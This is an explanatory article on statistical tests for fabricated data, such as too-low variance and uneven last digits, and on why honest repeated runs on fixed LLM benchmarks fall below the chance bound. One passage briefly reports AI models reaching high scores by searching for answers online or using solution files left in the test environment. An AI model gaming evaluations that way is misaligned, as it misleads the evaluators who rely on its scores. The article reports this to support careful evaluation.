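# Low-variance and last-digit tests for fabricated AI evaluation results: which checks hold for repeated benchmark runs

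## How reported numbers are tested for fabrication, and how a benchmark score is made

Data fabrication means inventing measurements. People who suspect it often have only the published numbers, so statisticians have developed ways to check whether numbers look like real measurements. Two of the best-known signs of fabrication are too little variation and an uneven spread of last digits. Repeated measurements vary by chance, so a set that agrees more closely than chance allows is suspicious. The last digit of a finely measured quantity should be about equally likely to be any of the ten digits, but people who make numbers up tend to favour some digits.

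Researchers developed both checks on data from fields such as psychology and laboratory biology. Language model scores are produced differently. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and evaluators may run the same model on it many times. Checking these scores is urgent now because AI agents write whole papers full of evaluation numbers. According to *FARS* (2026), which describes one automated research system, such papers can contain nonexistent citations and unverifiable results.

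### The logic of a forensic test

A forensic test starts from a null model, meaning an account of how honest numbers arise. The analyst picks a statistic that fabrication ought to disturb, such as the standard deviation of a set of scores, and works out how that statistic would vary across many honest data sets. Sometimes algebra is enough for this and sometimes it takes simulation. The p-value is the share of those honest data sets that would look at least as odd as the reported one. For a test that looks for too little scatter,

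p = P(S ≤ s, given the null model),

where s is the reported standard deviation and S is the standard deviation that an honest data set would show. A small p means that the reported numbers would be surprising if the null model were true.

Most of the difficulty lies in that last condition. Greenland and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that every statistical method rests on a "complex web of assumptions" about how people collected the data, analysed them and chose what to present. As *P-value, compatibility, and S-value* explains, a very small p-value means that the hypothesis is wrong, the background assumptions are wrong, or both, unless a rare event has occurred. In forensic work, the hypothesis is that the numbers are honest, and the background assumptions might be that the measurements were independent and that nobody rounded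 them. When the test rejects, the author may have invented the numbers, or the analyst may have misdescribed how honest numbers behave.

A last-digit test can flag honest scores if its null model is wrong, even when the arithmetic is right. On a benchmark with ten right-or-wrong items, every run score is a multiple of 10%, so every score printed as a whole percentage ends in zero. An analyst who assumes that all ten last digits are equally likely would calculate a probability of 1 in 1,000 that three honest scores in a row end in zero, when this outcome is certain.

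One safeguard is to try the null model first on data that nobody disputes. Pitt and Hill (2013), in *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Data*, did this with counts of cells and cell colonies from a single laboratory. They expected the last digits to be uniform, because nobody can control the size of a batch of many thousands of cells precisely enough to influence the final digit. One investigator's last digits departed from uniformity at any reasonable level of significance. The other investigators' digits were consistent with it, which shows that honest counts of this type behave as the null model predicts. The equivalent for language models would be to run a test on scores with complete public records before applying it to a doubtful table.

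James Heathers, who helped devise several of these checks, calls the wider practice forensic metascience. His *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (2025) describes it as using digital tools, statistical observation or plain human faculties to assess whether a scientific paper's features are consistent with one another. Heathers writes that the purpose is to "modify trust" and that the analysis "is not designed to 'find fraud'". Many of the checks are simple. Motulsky, in *Book Review*, notes that the book begins with checks such as whether percentages add up to 100.

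Crone and Green (2025) show the same restraint in *Tools of the data detective*, a review of the methods that psychologists use. They warn that a test's results can be misleading if its assumptions are violated, and that an anomaly alone cannot establish misconduct. They add that many of the methods originated in cases where fabrication was already suspected, so a method that worked on one notorious data set may not work on others. The sensible response to a surprising number is therefore to ask whoever published it for more information. For a benchmark table, that might mean asking what the figure after the ± sign means, or requesting the records of the runs.

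No published study seems to have applied the two classic tests systematically to language-model scores. The nearest work, *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026), compared 976 fake papers on language processing, which GPT-4o generated complete with result tables, with 1,012 papers by human authors. The fake tables were more regular than the human ones. On average, the most common value made up about 20% of the numbers in a GPT-4o table, against 11% in a human one, and 42% of columns rose or fell without a break, against 19%. A classifier trained on features like these caught 93% of the fake papers in the test set and wrongly flagged about 5% of the human ones.

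The same classifier caught only 22% of fake papers written by a newer model, GPT-5.2. Much of its success on the GPT-4o papers may also have little to do with the invented values, because features that describe a table's shape, such as its numbers of rows and columns, separated those papers from the human ones almost as well as the full set of features did. Unlike a forensic test, the classifier learns how two sets of papers differ, and it has no null model for how much one model's score should vary from run to run. When Huang and colleagues tried it on 1,469 papers from a leading conference, it flagged 17, which they treat as candidates for manual review and not as evidence of misconduct.

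### From items to a reported score

A null model for benchmark scores must reflect how people produce them. A benchmark contains N items, each a question or task. The AI model attempts each item, and a grader marks the attempt, usually as right (1) or wrong (0), though some benchmarks give partial credit. A run is one pass over all N items. The run score is the share of items solved, or the mean item score if there is partial credit. Evaluators often carry out several runs (R) and report the mean run score.

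Evaluators repeat runs because a language model can answer the same item differently each time. It writes one word or word fragment at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates with probabilities attached. The sampling temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidates, and at zero the model always takes the top one. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator behind the draws, so reusing it should in principle reproduce them. Where software cannot check an answer directly, evaluators may use an LLM grader, a language model that marks answers against written criteria.

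Outputs still vary when the temperature is set to zero, for reasons such as the way a provider's servers batch requests, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide recommends several attempts at each item, both to reduce uncertainty and to measure this variation.

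To show how the usual statistics are calculated from the marks, suppose a model attempts ten items in each of three runs.

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Share of runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 9 and 10 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Run score | 70% | 60% | 80% | mean 70% |

The run-to-run standard deviation describes how far the run scores typically lie from their mean. Here the differences from the mean are 0, −10 and +10 percentage points. Their squares add up to 200. Dividing by R − 1, which is 2, gives 100, and the square root is 10 points. All of this scatter comes from items 6, 7 and 8, because the model solved the first five items every time and failed the last two every time.

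The standard error indicates roughly how far the mean of three runs might lie from the mean of a very large number of runs on the same ten items. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 10/√3, or about 5.8 points. More runs shrink the standard error towards zero but only make the estimate of the standard deviation more precise, because the standard deviation is a property of the model and the items.

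Another common standard error estimates how much the score would vary with a different set of ten items, treating the current ten as a sample from a much larger stock of similar questions. To calculate it, an evaluator takes the share of runs in which the model solved each item, finds the standard deviation of those ten shares (about 39.9 points) and divides by √10. The result is 12.6 points, more than twice the standard error over runs.

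*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of noise in benchmark scores. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same item, and data noise comes from the choice of items in the benchmark. Repeated runs on a fixed set of items reveal only prediction noise. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the item results divided by the square root of the number of items, gives valid error bars for generalized accuracy but makes them too wide for benchmark accuracy.

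A paper could honestly report the same thirty marks as 70 ± 10, 70 ± 5.8 or 70 ± 12.6. Wang divides by the full count when estimating variance across items, whereas many textbooks divide by one less. With ten items, that choice turns 12.6 into 12.0, but with three runs it turns a standard deviation of 10 into 8.2. These conventions matter when checking for suspiciously small scatter. A reader who mistakes the 5.8 for a standard deviation will think the runs agreed 1.7 times as closely as they did. With 25 runs, the same mistake would make the scatter look five times too small, and an honest table would look suspicious.

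### Fabrication and its look-alikes

Crone and Green define fabrication as an intentional attempt to create new, false data, and falsification as the intentional alteration of real data. The legal definition in the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2024), which covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, also excludes "honest error or differences of opinion". A statistical test can detect patterns in the numbers but not intent, and a misleading benchmark score can arise in several quite different ways.

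If someone fabricated a score outright, no run produced it, so the most telling sign is the lack of any record of the model's answers, though the fabricator may invent a record too. The reported figures may also be arithmetically impossible, such as a mean that no whole number of solved items could produce.

With selective reporting, every number comes from a real run, the records exist and the arithmetic is correct, but some runs are left out. In the invented example, an evaluator who quietly dropped the second run would report a mean of 75% instead of 70% and a standard deviation of 7.1 points instead of 10, making the model look better and more consistent than it is. A milder version can happen without intent to deceive. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model, and the Network's guide lists doing this on the same items used for the final score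 among the most common and consequential mistakes. New items would tend to give a lower score in that case, as would new runs when someone has dropped the bad ones.

Selective omission of data can be very hard to distinguish from fabrication with statistics alone. Crone and Green recount how the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn ran simulations and found that data reported by the social psychologist Dirk Smeesters were highly unlikely to have come from a natural sampling process. Smeesters admitted leaving out data to reach statistical significance. When a committee wanted to check whether he had also fabricated data, he said the data no longer existed because a home computer had died. The simulations had shown that the results needed explaining, but the raw data would have been needed to determine whether he had only omitted data or also fabricated it.

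A test set is contaminated when the model was trained on its items or close copies of them. The model really does achieve the reported score, and rerunning the benchmark will confirm it, but the score is a poor guide to what the model can do. Contamination can be detected by a drop in performance on new items of the same kind. It may also reduce the variation between runs, because a model that has memorised an answer is likely to give it every time. A contaminated benchmark could therefore produce low variance, a classic sign of fabrication, even though nobody invented the results.

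Many kinds of honest error can make reported scores wrong or inconsistent. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) cites as a warning a group of 11 papers whose overly optimistic results came from a systematic data leak in the evaluation method. Models also sometimes get high scores in ways the evaluators did not intend, such as searching for the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. The Network's guide advises evaluators to read the transcripts, because this behaviour is visible there but not in the average score. The guide also warns that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model because of a software bug or a less precise numerical format. Two careful teams can then publish different scores for what they believe is the same model.

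## The low-variance test and the multinomial bound

The low-variance test checks whether measurements agree too closely. It is much older than the simulations Simonsohn ran on Smeesters's results. Ronald Fisher used a version of it in 1936 on the pea-breeding experiments that Gregor Mendel had published seventy years earlier.

### Mendel's peas

Mendel crossed garden peas and counted how many offspring showed each form of a trait. His theory of inheritance predicted simple ratios. In one experiment, it predicted that three-quarters of 7,324 seeds, or 5,493, would be round. Mendel counted 5,474. Chance typically shifts such a count by about 37 seeds, so a miss of 19 is unremarkable. Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, examined whether the misses from all the experiments combined were too small.

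He used the chi-square statistic. For each category, the analyst squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. The round and wrinkled seeds give 19²/5,493 + 19²/1,831, or 0.26. If the theory is correct and the counts are honest, the statistic averages 1 per degree of freedom. The degrees of freedom are the number of counts that can vary independently once the total is fixed, so an experiment with two categories has one.

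Fisher looked for unusually small chi-squared values, whereas statisticians usually look for large ones, which suggest that the theory is wrong. He reasoned that "most men underestimate the frequency of large deviations arising by chance", so invented data should tend to fit too well. The chi-squared values for Mendel's experiments add up to 41.6 on 84 degrees of freedom, about half the expected total. In Fisher's table, the chance of such a close fit is 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and estimated the chance at 2 in 100,000.

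Fisher also found counts that matched a slightly wrong prediction. To learn whether a plant was pure-bred or a hybrid, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and looked for the recessive form of the trait. A hybrid's ten offspring all lack that form 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so Mendel should have mistaken some hybrids for pure-bred plants. Among 600 plants he should have recorded about 222 as pure-bred, but he reported 201, close to the 200 he expected. Fisher concluded that someone, possibly an assistant who knew what Mendel expected, had falsified the data of most of the experiments.

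Pires and Branco propose an explanation for Mendel's results that doesn't involve deliberate fraud. In their model, Mendel repeated any experiment whose fit was poor enough to give a p-value below some cut-off, and reported the better of the two results. A cut-off of about 0.2 matches the data best, which means repeating about a fifth of the experiments. Under this model, the chance of a total as low as Mendel's rises to about 34%. But there is little direct evidence for it. Mendel mentioned several further experiments without giving most of their results, but in the one case where he described repeating an experiment because of a poor fit, he reported both outcomes.

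Pea geneticists still disagree about Mendel's data, according to the review *Mendel: From genes to genome* (2022). One collected other breeders' data published since 1927 and found that peas do not generally produce ratios as close to theory as Mendel's, which rules out a biological explanation. *Mendel's pea crosses* (Ellis, Hofer and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the original experiments and found nothing remarkable. Part of the disagreement is about the null model. After allowing for the misclassified hybrids, the review calculated an average chi-square of 0.90 for 27 of Mendel's comparisons, close to the 1 expected by chance.

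### Smeesters's twelve groups

Mendel's theory gave exact ratios to compare his counts with. Most psychological theories predict only that one group will score higher than another, so *Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012) compared group averages with one another instead. In the experiment by Smeesters and a colleague, 169 people in twelve groups received instructions in a red, blue or white folder, wrote about a subject such as Albert Einstein or the model Kate Moss, and then took a 20-question quiz. The researchers predicted that six groups would do well and six would do badly.

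The results matched the prediction, but the six low averages all lay between 9.07 and 9.78, and the six high ones between 11.43 and 12.07. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.9, and each group had about 14 people, so the group averages should have a standard deviation of about 2.9/√14, or 0.78, through chance alone. The reported averages had standard deviations of 0.24 in the low set and 0.23 in the high set, about 31% of that.

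Simonsohn then simulated the experiment 100,000 times. He gave all six groups in each set the same true average. This assumption favoured Smeesters, because real differences between groups would have spread the averages further. Only 21 simulations produced averages as similar as the published ones.

Because he had chosen this test after noticing the similarity, Simonsohn applied it to two other papers by Smeesters, where it gave probabilities of 0.00011 and 0.0023. He also obtained the individual quiz scores and drew his simulated samples from them, in case their distribution was unusual. The probabilities hardly changed. Different evidence came from a study that asked people how much they would pay for each of two very similar T-shirts. In Smeesters's data, people who offered more for one shirt tended to offer less for the other (a correlation of −0.67). When Simonsohn ran the study himself,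 the correlation was +0.80.

Mendel's data are mathematically about as improbable as those of the psychologist Smeesters, but *Fake Data* (Simonsohn, 2014), a later post on the blog Data Colada, argues that only Smeesters's data make a compelling case for fabrication. Mendel had a reason to want results close to his predictions. He might have discarded a few plants or repeated a disappointing experiment, and either would have produced the pattern that Fisher found.

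Smeesters needed the low groups to differ from the high groups, but he gained nothing from making the low groups resemble one another. Simonsohn argues that the omissions Smeesters admitted cannot explain the similarity either. Dropping extreme scores reduces the standard deviation against which the analyst judges the gaps between averages, so it would have made the averages within each set look too different.

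The argument works only if the analyst knows how ordinary selection would affect the numbers. An evaluator may want a model to look reliable in a benchmark table, and so have a reason to prefer small scatter. Dropping an outlying run could then explain the low variance, as repeating experiments could explain Mendel's results.

### Triplicate cell counts

Pitt and Hill's study of laboratory notebooks is closer to benchmark practice because it examines repeated measurements of the same quantity. Researchers in the laboratory measured how many hamster cells survived radiation. For each treatment, a researcher prepared three dishes, counted the colonies that grew in each and used the average. Someone who wanted a particular average could record it as one of the three counts and make up the other two at roughly equal distances above and below it.

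Pitt and Hill calculated how often this pattern arises by chance, treating the three counts as independent draws from one Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts. The probability that one of the three equals their rounded average is about 0.40 when the expected count is 3, 0.26 when it is 20 and less than 0.14 when it is 100.

The published version, *Statistical analysis of numerical preclinical radiobiological data*, applied the model to 1,343 triples from one researcher's notebooks. The model predicted that about 220 triples would contain their own average, with a standard deviation of 13, but 690 did. Among 572 triples from nine colleagues, 109 did, almost exactly the number the model predicted.

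The same researcher's last digits are just as clearly uneven. If all ten digits are equally likely, the chi-square statistic should average 9. It was 456 for 5,155 cell counts that the researcher had copied from an electronic counter. It was 16 for the colleagues' 2,942 counts, which is high but within the range of chance. The last two digits matched in 12.3% of the researcher's counts and 9.9% of the colleagues', compared with about 10% expected by chance.

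In the comparison data, the last digits of the colleagues' 1,814 colony counts are unusually even, with a chi-square of only 1.65. The probability of a value that low is 0.4%, using the lower tail as Fisher did for Mendel's results. The study tested seven sets of digits, and the chance that at least one would look this even is about 3%. Nobody disputes these counts, but an analyst searching only for data that fit too well might have flagged them.

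Pitt and Hill conclude that the researcher did not obtain the data the same way the colleagues did. Hill also sued the university and two colleagues, alleging that a grant application relied on fabricated data. The trial court granted the defendants summary judgment, ending the case without a trial, and a US appeals court upheld the decision in an opinion by Judge Scirica.

### The variance expected by chance

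To apply the low-variance test to a benchmark, the analyst needs to know how much run scores should vary by chance. The pooled multinomial bound is one way to calculate this. Suppose each item can earn one of several scores, v₁, v₂ and so on. Let q_k be the share of all item results, pooled over items and runs, that earned v_k. The null model treats every item result as a random draw from this pool.

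The mean of one draw is the sum of v_k q_k. Its variance is the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean score:

Σ v_k² q_k − (Σ v_k q_k)².

A run score is the average of N such draws. If the draws are independent, their variances add, so the total score has N times the variance of one draw. Dividing the total by N to get the average divides the variance by N². The variance of a run score is therefore

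[Σ v_k² q_k − (Σ v_k q_k)²] / N.

"Multinomial" refers to the distribution of the number of items at each score level. Right-or-wrong items score only 0 or 1, and squaring doesn't change either value, so both sums equal the mean score p. The formula then becomes (p − p²)/N, or p(1−p)/N.

On a benchmark with 100 right-or-wrong items and a mean score of 70%, the variance of run scores should be 0.7 × 0.3/100, or 0.0021, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If items can also earn half marks, and 60% of results earn full marks, 20% half marks and 20% nothing, the mean is still 70%, but the mean squared score is 0.65. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.49, and dividing by 100 gives a variance of 0.0016, or a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

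For item scores between 0 and 1, the right-or-wrong formula therefore gives a larger variance than the full formula whenever some results earn partial marks, and the same variance otherwise. An analyst who mistakenly uses it for partial-credit scores will expect too much scatter, and honest runs will look suspiciously alike.

### The test and its premises

Let s be the run-to-run standard deviation over R runs. The test statistic is

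X² = (R − 1)s² / bound,

with s and the bound in the same units. If run scores roughly follow a normal distribution, as they do when there are many items and the mean score is not close to 0 or 100%, X² follows a chi-square distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. One degree is lost because the analyst measures the scatter around the runs' own mean. Honest runs should give a value of about R − 1 on average. The p-value is the probability that a chi-square variable with R − 1 degrees of freedom would be as small as X² or smaller.

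Suppose a paper reports five run scores of 70, 71, 70, 69 and 70% on the benchmark with 100 right-or-wrong items. The sum of squared differences from the mean, (R − 1)s², is 2. The bound is 21 squared percentage points, so X² is 2/21, or 0.095. With four degrees of freedom, the probability of a value this low is about 0.001.

If we treat each of Smeesters's two sets of six averages as six repeated measurements, the two sets together give an X² of 0.95 on 10 degrees of freedom. The probability of an X² this low is about 14 in 100,000, close to the 21 in 100,000 that Simonsohn found by simulation.

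The calculation for benchmark scores relies on four premises:

- The run score is the average of the marks on N separate items, all with equal weight. An average of several category averages can have a different variance.
- Items are independent within a run, so success on one does not change the chance of success on another.
- Every item has the same outcome probabilities, or each run draws fresh items at random from a large stock.
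- Runs are independent of one another, which shared seeds, among other things, can prevent.

The formula also holds for items of varying difficulty if each run draws new ones at random, because a randomly drawn item has the pooled chance of success. The older cases met this condition by design. Mendel grew new plants for each experiment, Smeesters reported different people in each group, and Pitt and Hill's colleagues put new cells in each dish. A standard benchmark reuses the same items in every run, and some are much harder than others, so the formula gives an upper bound on the variance rather than an estimate of it.

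### What a few runs can show

Evaluators often report three or five runs, which give only a rough idea of the true scatter. The table shows how small the observed standard deviation must be, as a fraction of the expected one, to be significant at the 5% level. The last column gives the chance that the test flags runs whose true scatter is half the expected size.

| Runs | Observed ÷ expected standard deviation must be below | Chance of flagging runs with half the expected scatter |
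|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.23 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 85% |

If someone invented three scores with half the natural scatter, the test would miss them about four times out of five. With ten runs it would usually catch them, but it would also flag 85% of honest ten-run results if the true scatter were half the bound. Extra runs make the test better at detecting scores that vary less than the null model predicts, whether the scores were invented or the model overstates the scatter.

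With two runs the test can fail, because scores change in steps of one item. On the benchmark with 100 items and a mean of 70%, only an exact tie falls below the threshold of 0.06. A tie makes both the standard deviation and the p-value from the chi-square formula zero. But two genuine runs would tie about 6% of the time under the same null model, so no possible result is significant at 5%. When there are few items or few runs, simulating the scores is safer than relying on the formula.

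*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports real results from three repeated runs. The benchmark asks coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) to speed up 32 scientific programs. A correct program scores the fraction of running time it saves, so doubling the speed scores 0.5, and an incorrect program scores zero. Across eight agents on the first version of the benchmark, the standard deviation over three runs ranged from 0.55 percentage points for Hy3, which scored 11.16, 12.05 and 12.17%, to 3.87 for Hy4-Preview.

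This sevenfold range could arise by chance even if all eight agents were equally steady. If each had a true standard deviation of 2.45 points, the square root of their average variance, nine out of ten three-run standard deviations would fall between about 0.55 and 4.2 points. That is almost exactly the range that Liu and colleagues found.

Comparing these figures with the bound requires the distribution of item scores. Liu and colleagues give enough detail to estimate it for another agent, GPT-6 Astra, on a later version of the benchmark:

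| Speedup | Programs | Assumed item score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 times, or incorrect | 8 | 0.10 |
| 1.25 to 2 times | 7 | 0.35 |
| 2 to 5 times | 13 | 0.65 |
| 5 to 10 times | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 times or more | 3 | 0.95 |

Each assumed score is the midpoint of its band. These scores give a mean of 48%, close to the reported 47.2%, and the full formula gives an expected standard deviation of 4.9 points. The right-or-wrong formula would have given 8.8. GPT-6 Astra's standard deviation over three runs was 2.48 points, about half the 4.9-point bound. The probability of a standard deviation this low or lower is about 23%, so it would not raise suspicion.

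The low-variance test would flag Hy3's results. At Hy3's mean score, the right-or-wrong formula gives an expected standard deviation of 5.7 points. If partial credit lowers this in the same proportion as for GPT-6 Astra, the bound is about 3.2 points. The observed standard deviation of 0.55 points is 0.17 times that bound, below the threshold of 0.23, and the probability of a ratio this low by chance is about 3%. This result alone means little, because a reader who checks eight agents at the 5% level has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm even if every premise holds.

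Fisher overcame the weakness of single experiments by adding their statistics together, and an analyst can do the same with the rows of a benchmark table. With the same rough adjustment for partial credit, the eight agents give a combined X² of 5.4 on 16 degrees of freedom, and the probability of a total this low is about 0.6%. Checking many rows can no longer explain the result, because the total includes all of them. The low total still isn't a reason to think that Liu and colleagues invented their scores, since every run used the same 32 tasks and the null model assumes that all tasks are equally hard.

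## Why repeated runs on a fixed test set fall below the bound

The pooled multinomial bound treats differences in item difficulty as chance, but a fixed benchmark has the same hard items in every run. The spread of scores from honest runs should therefore fall below the bound, and on some benchmarks it falls far below.

### The variance when items stay the same

The item success probability p_i is the chance that the model solves item i on a fresh attempt. A right-or-wrong mark on that item has variance p_i(1 − p_i). This is 0.25 when p_i is one half, and zero when the model always solves the item or never does. If the attempts are independent, averaging the N marks gives

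variance of a run score = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / N² = [mean of p_i(1 − p_i)] / N.

To compare this with the bound, write p_i(1 − p_i) as p_i − p_i². The mean of p_i is the expected score p. The mean of p_i² is p² + V, where V is the variance of the item success probabilities around p. The formula then becomes

variance of a run score = [p(1 − p) − V] / N.

Without the V term, this expression is the bound. V can't be negative, so the expected variance for a fixed set of items can't exceed the bound, and equals it only if every item is equally hard for the model. V is largest when every p_i is either 0 or 1. It then equals p(1 − p), and the expected variance is zero.

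Two invented benchmarks of 100 items each show the extremes. A model averages 50% on both. On the first, it has a 50% chance of solving each item, so the standard deviation of its run scores is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. On the second, it always solves the same 50 items and never solves the others, so every run scores exactly 50% and the standard deviation is zero. The bound is 5 points in both cases. The low-variance test would therefore give a p-value of zero to five honestly reported scores of 50% from the second benchmark, even though no other result was possible.

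Real benchmarks lie in between. If the model always solves 40 items, never solves another 40 and has an even chance on the remaining 20, the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 2.2 points. A reader who knows only the number of items, the mean score and the reported standard deviation can't tell which of these benchmarks produced the scores. Those three numbers set an upper limit on the spread of genuine scores but no lower limit above zero, so the reader can't use them to show that the scores are too close together.

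The same argument works for partial credit. The variance of a run score is the variance of each item's score over repeated attempts, averaged across items and divided by N. This equals the full multinomial formula minus 1/N times the variance of the items' mean scores.

The bound applies to the expected variance, so a particular set of runs can exceed it by chance. On LiveMCPBench, a tool-use benchmark with a partly random grader, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found a standard deviation of 5.4 points over 23 runs, compared with a bound of 4.7.

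### Estimating the scatter from pass@2

The expected variance depends on how often the model's result on an item changes between runs, and two common benchmark statistics contain this information. Averaged over items, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With a single attempt, both equal the expected score.

For one item, two attempts both succeed with probability p_i². At least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)², which is 2p_i − p_i². Subtracting p_i from the second expression gives p_i − p_i², and so does subtracting the first expression from p_i. Averaging over items gives

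expected variance of a run score = (pass@2 − pass@1) / N = (pass@1 − pass^2) / N,

with all scores written as fractions. A second attempt can't improve the score on items the model always solves, or on those it never solves. The gain from a second attempt therefore measures how much the results vary.

Two runs are enough for a rough estimate. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* describes two runs of the model Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The agent repairs the code, and automated tests check the repair. The runs scored 70.6% and 72.8%, and the agent solved 53 tasks in only one of the two runs. It solved 66.4% of tasks in both runs and 77% in at least one.

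The mean score (pass@1) is 71.7%, which is 5.3 percentage points below pass@2 and 5.3 points above pass^2. The expected standard deviation is therefore √(0.053/500), or 1.03 points, just over half the bound of 2.01 points.

With more runs, an item solved in c of R attempts contributes c(R − c) / [R(R − 1)], and the average of these contributions estimates pass@2 minus pass@1. In the ten-item example at the start, the model solved items 6, 7 and 8 in two of three runs, so each contributes 1/3, and the other seven contribute 0. The average is 0.1. Dividing it by the number of items, ten, gives a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 10 points. The three run scores happen to have exactly that standard deviation, while the bound is 14.5 points.

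The R − 1 matters when there are few runs. Multiplying the share of attempts that succeeded by the share that failed would give 2/9 for each of those three items instead of 1/3, making the expected variance a third too small.

Item results also give a much more precise estimate of the variance than run scores do. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 items, with an even chance of success on every item, the estimate based on run scores is typically off by about 71% and the one based on item results by about 3%. The first estimate therefore has about 500 times the variance of the second. The advantage is largest when the chances are even, but it also holds more generally because the estimate draws on 500 item results instead of five run scores.

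An analyst who has pass@2 can therefore replace the bound in the low-variance test with a realistic expected variance, which makes the test fairer. But if pass@2 came from the same runs as the standard deviation, the test only checks whether the two figures are consistent. It might catch someone who made up the mean, standard deviation and pass@2 separately, but it would probably miss someone who made up the result of every attempt and then calculated the summary figures correctly.

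### Twelve honest sets of scores that fail the test

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) has the largest public set of repeated runs suitable for trying the test. The runs used three models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. They were nano-agent, a minimal scaffold the researchers wrote, and the more elaborate R2E-Gym.

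The researchers ran each combination at two temperature settings, one of them zero, which made twelve configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, giving 60,000 recorded attempts.

Devstral-2 on nano-agent averaged 63.5% at its usual temperature, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The bound is √(0.635 × 0.365/500), or 2.15 points, so the test statistic is 9 × 1.1²/2.15², or 2.35. With nine degrees of freedom, the chance of a value this low is about 1.5%, so the test would flag the result.

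The table applies the same calculation to all twelve configurations, starting with the lowest p-value.

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation (points) | Bound (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% | 0.7 | 1.66 | 0.004 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 2.08 | 0.010 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 2.15 | 0.015 |
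| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 1.80 | 0.027 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% | 1.5 | 2.13 | 0.12 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 1.5 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0 | 16.4% | 1.2 | 1.66 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 1.91 | 0.15 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8% | 1.6 | 2.15 | 0.16 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0 | 35.4% | 1.7 | 2.14 | 0.23 |
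| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2% | 1.5 | 1.76 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 1.86 | 0.51 |

All twelve standard deviations are below the bound, four of them significantly so at the 5% level. The chi-square statistics sum to 53.0 across configurations, on 108 degrees of freedom. If the bound were the right null model, the chance of a total this low would be about 2 in a million.

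The total is about half of what the null model predicts, as it was for Mendel's peas, but the probability of a total this low is far smaller than Fisher's 7 in 100,000. There is no reason to doubt the scores Bjarnason and colleagues reported, yet an analyst who treated the bound as the expected variance would have a stronger statistical case against them than Fisher had against Mendel's data.

Reporting conventions don't explain the result. The researchers rounded the standard deviations to one decimal place, but even if every true value were 0.05 points higher, the probability would still be about 1 in 100,000. If they calculated the standard deviations by dividing by n, the number of runs, instead of n − 1, it would be about 3 in 100,000. The chi-square calculation assumes that run scores are roughly normal, and a standard normality check found a significant departure in only one configuration.

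The scatter across repeated runs falls below the bound because the tasks differ in difficulty. Bjarnason and colleagues report that Devstral-2 on nano-agent had a pass^5 of 49.1% and a pass@5 of 76.2%. The model would solve about half of the tasks in all five attempts and fail about a quarter every time, so most tasks add little or nothing to the scatter.

These figures are enough to estimate the expected standard deviation if we assume a distribution for the success probabilities across items. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that can put most of their weight near the two ends. Fitting it to the mean and pass^5 gives a standard deviation of 1.17 points, and fitting it to the mean and pass@5 gives 1.13. The observed value was 1.1 points.

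The same calculation works for DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, which had a pass^5 of 15.5% and a pass@5 of 52.9%. More of its tasks had uncertain outcomes, and the expected standard deviation is 1.3 to 1.4 points, compared with an observed 1.5. Both results are well within the error of a standard deviation measured from ten runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues also show that a model can fail a task in one run and solve it in another. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens (words or word fragments) in two attempts to change how the web framework Django handles pages. In one attempt, the model then planned to search for a particular piece of code, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it planned to check Django's source code more broadly, found the right place and succeeded. Scatter between runs comes only from tasks like this one, not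 from tasks the model always solves or always fails.

### Prediction noise and data noise

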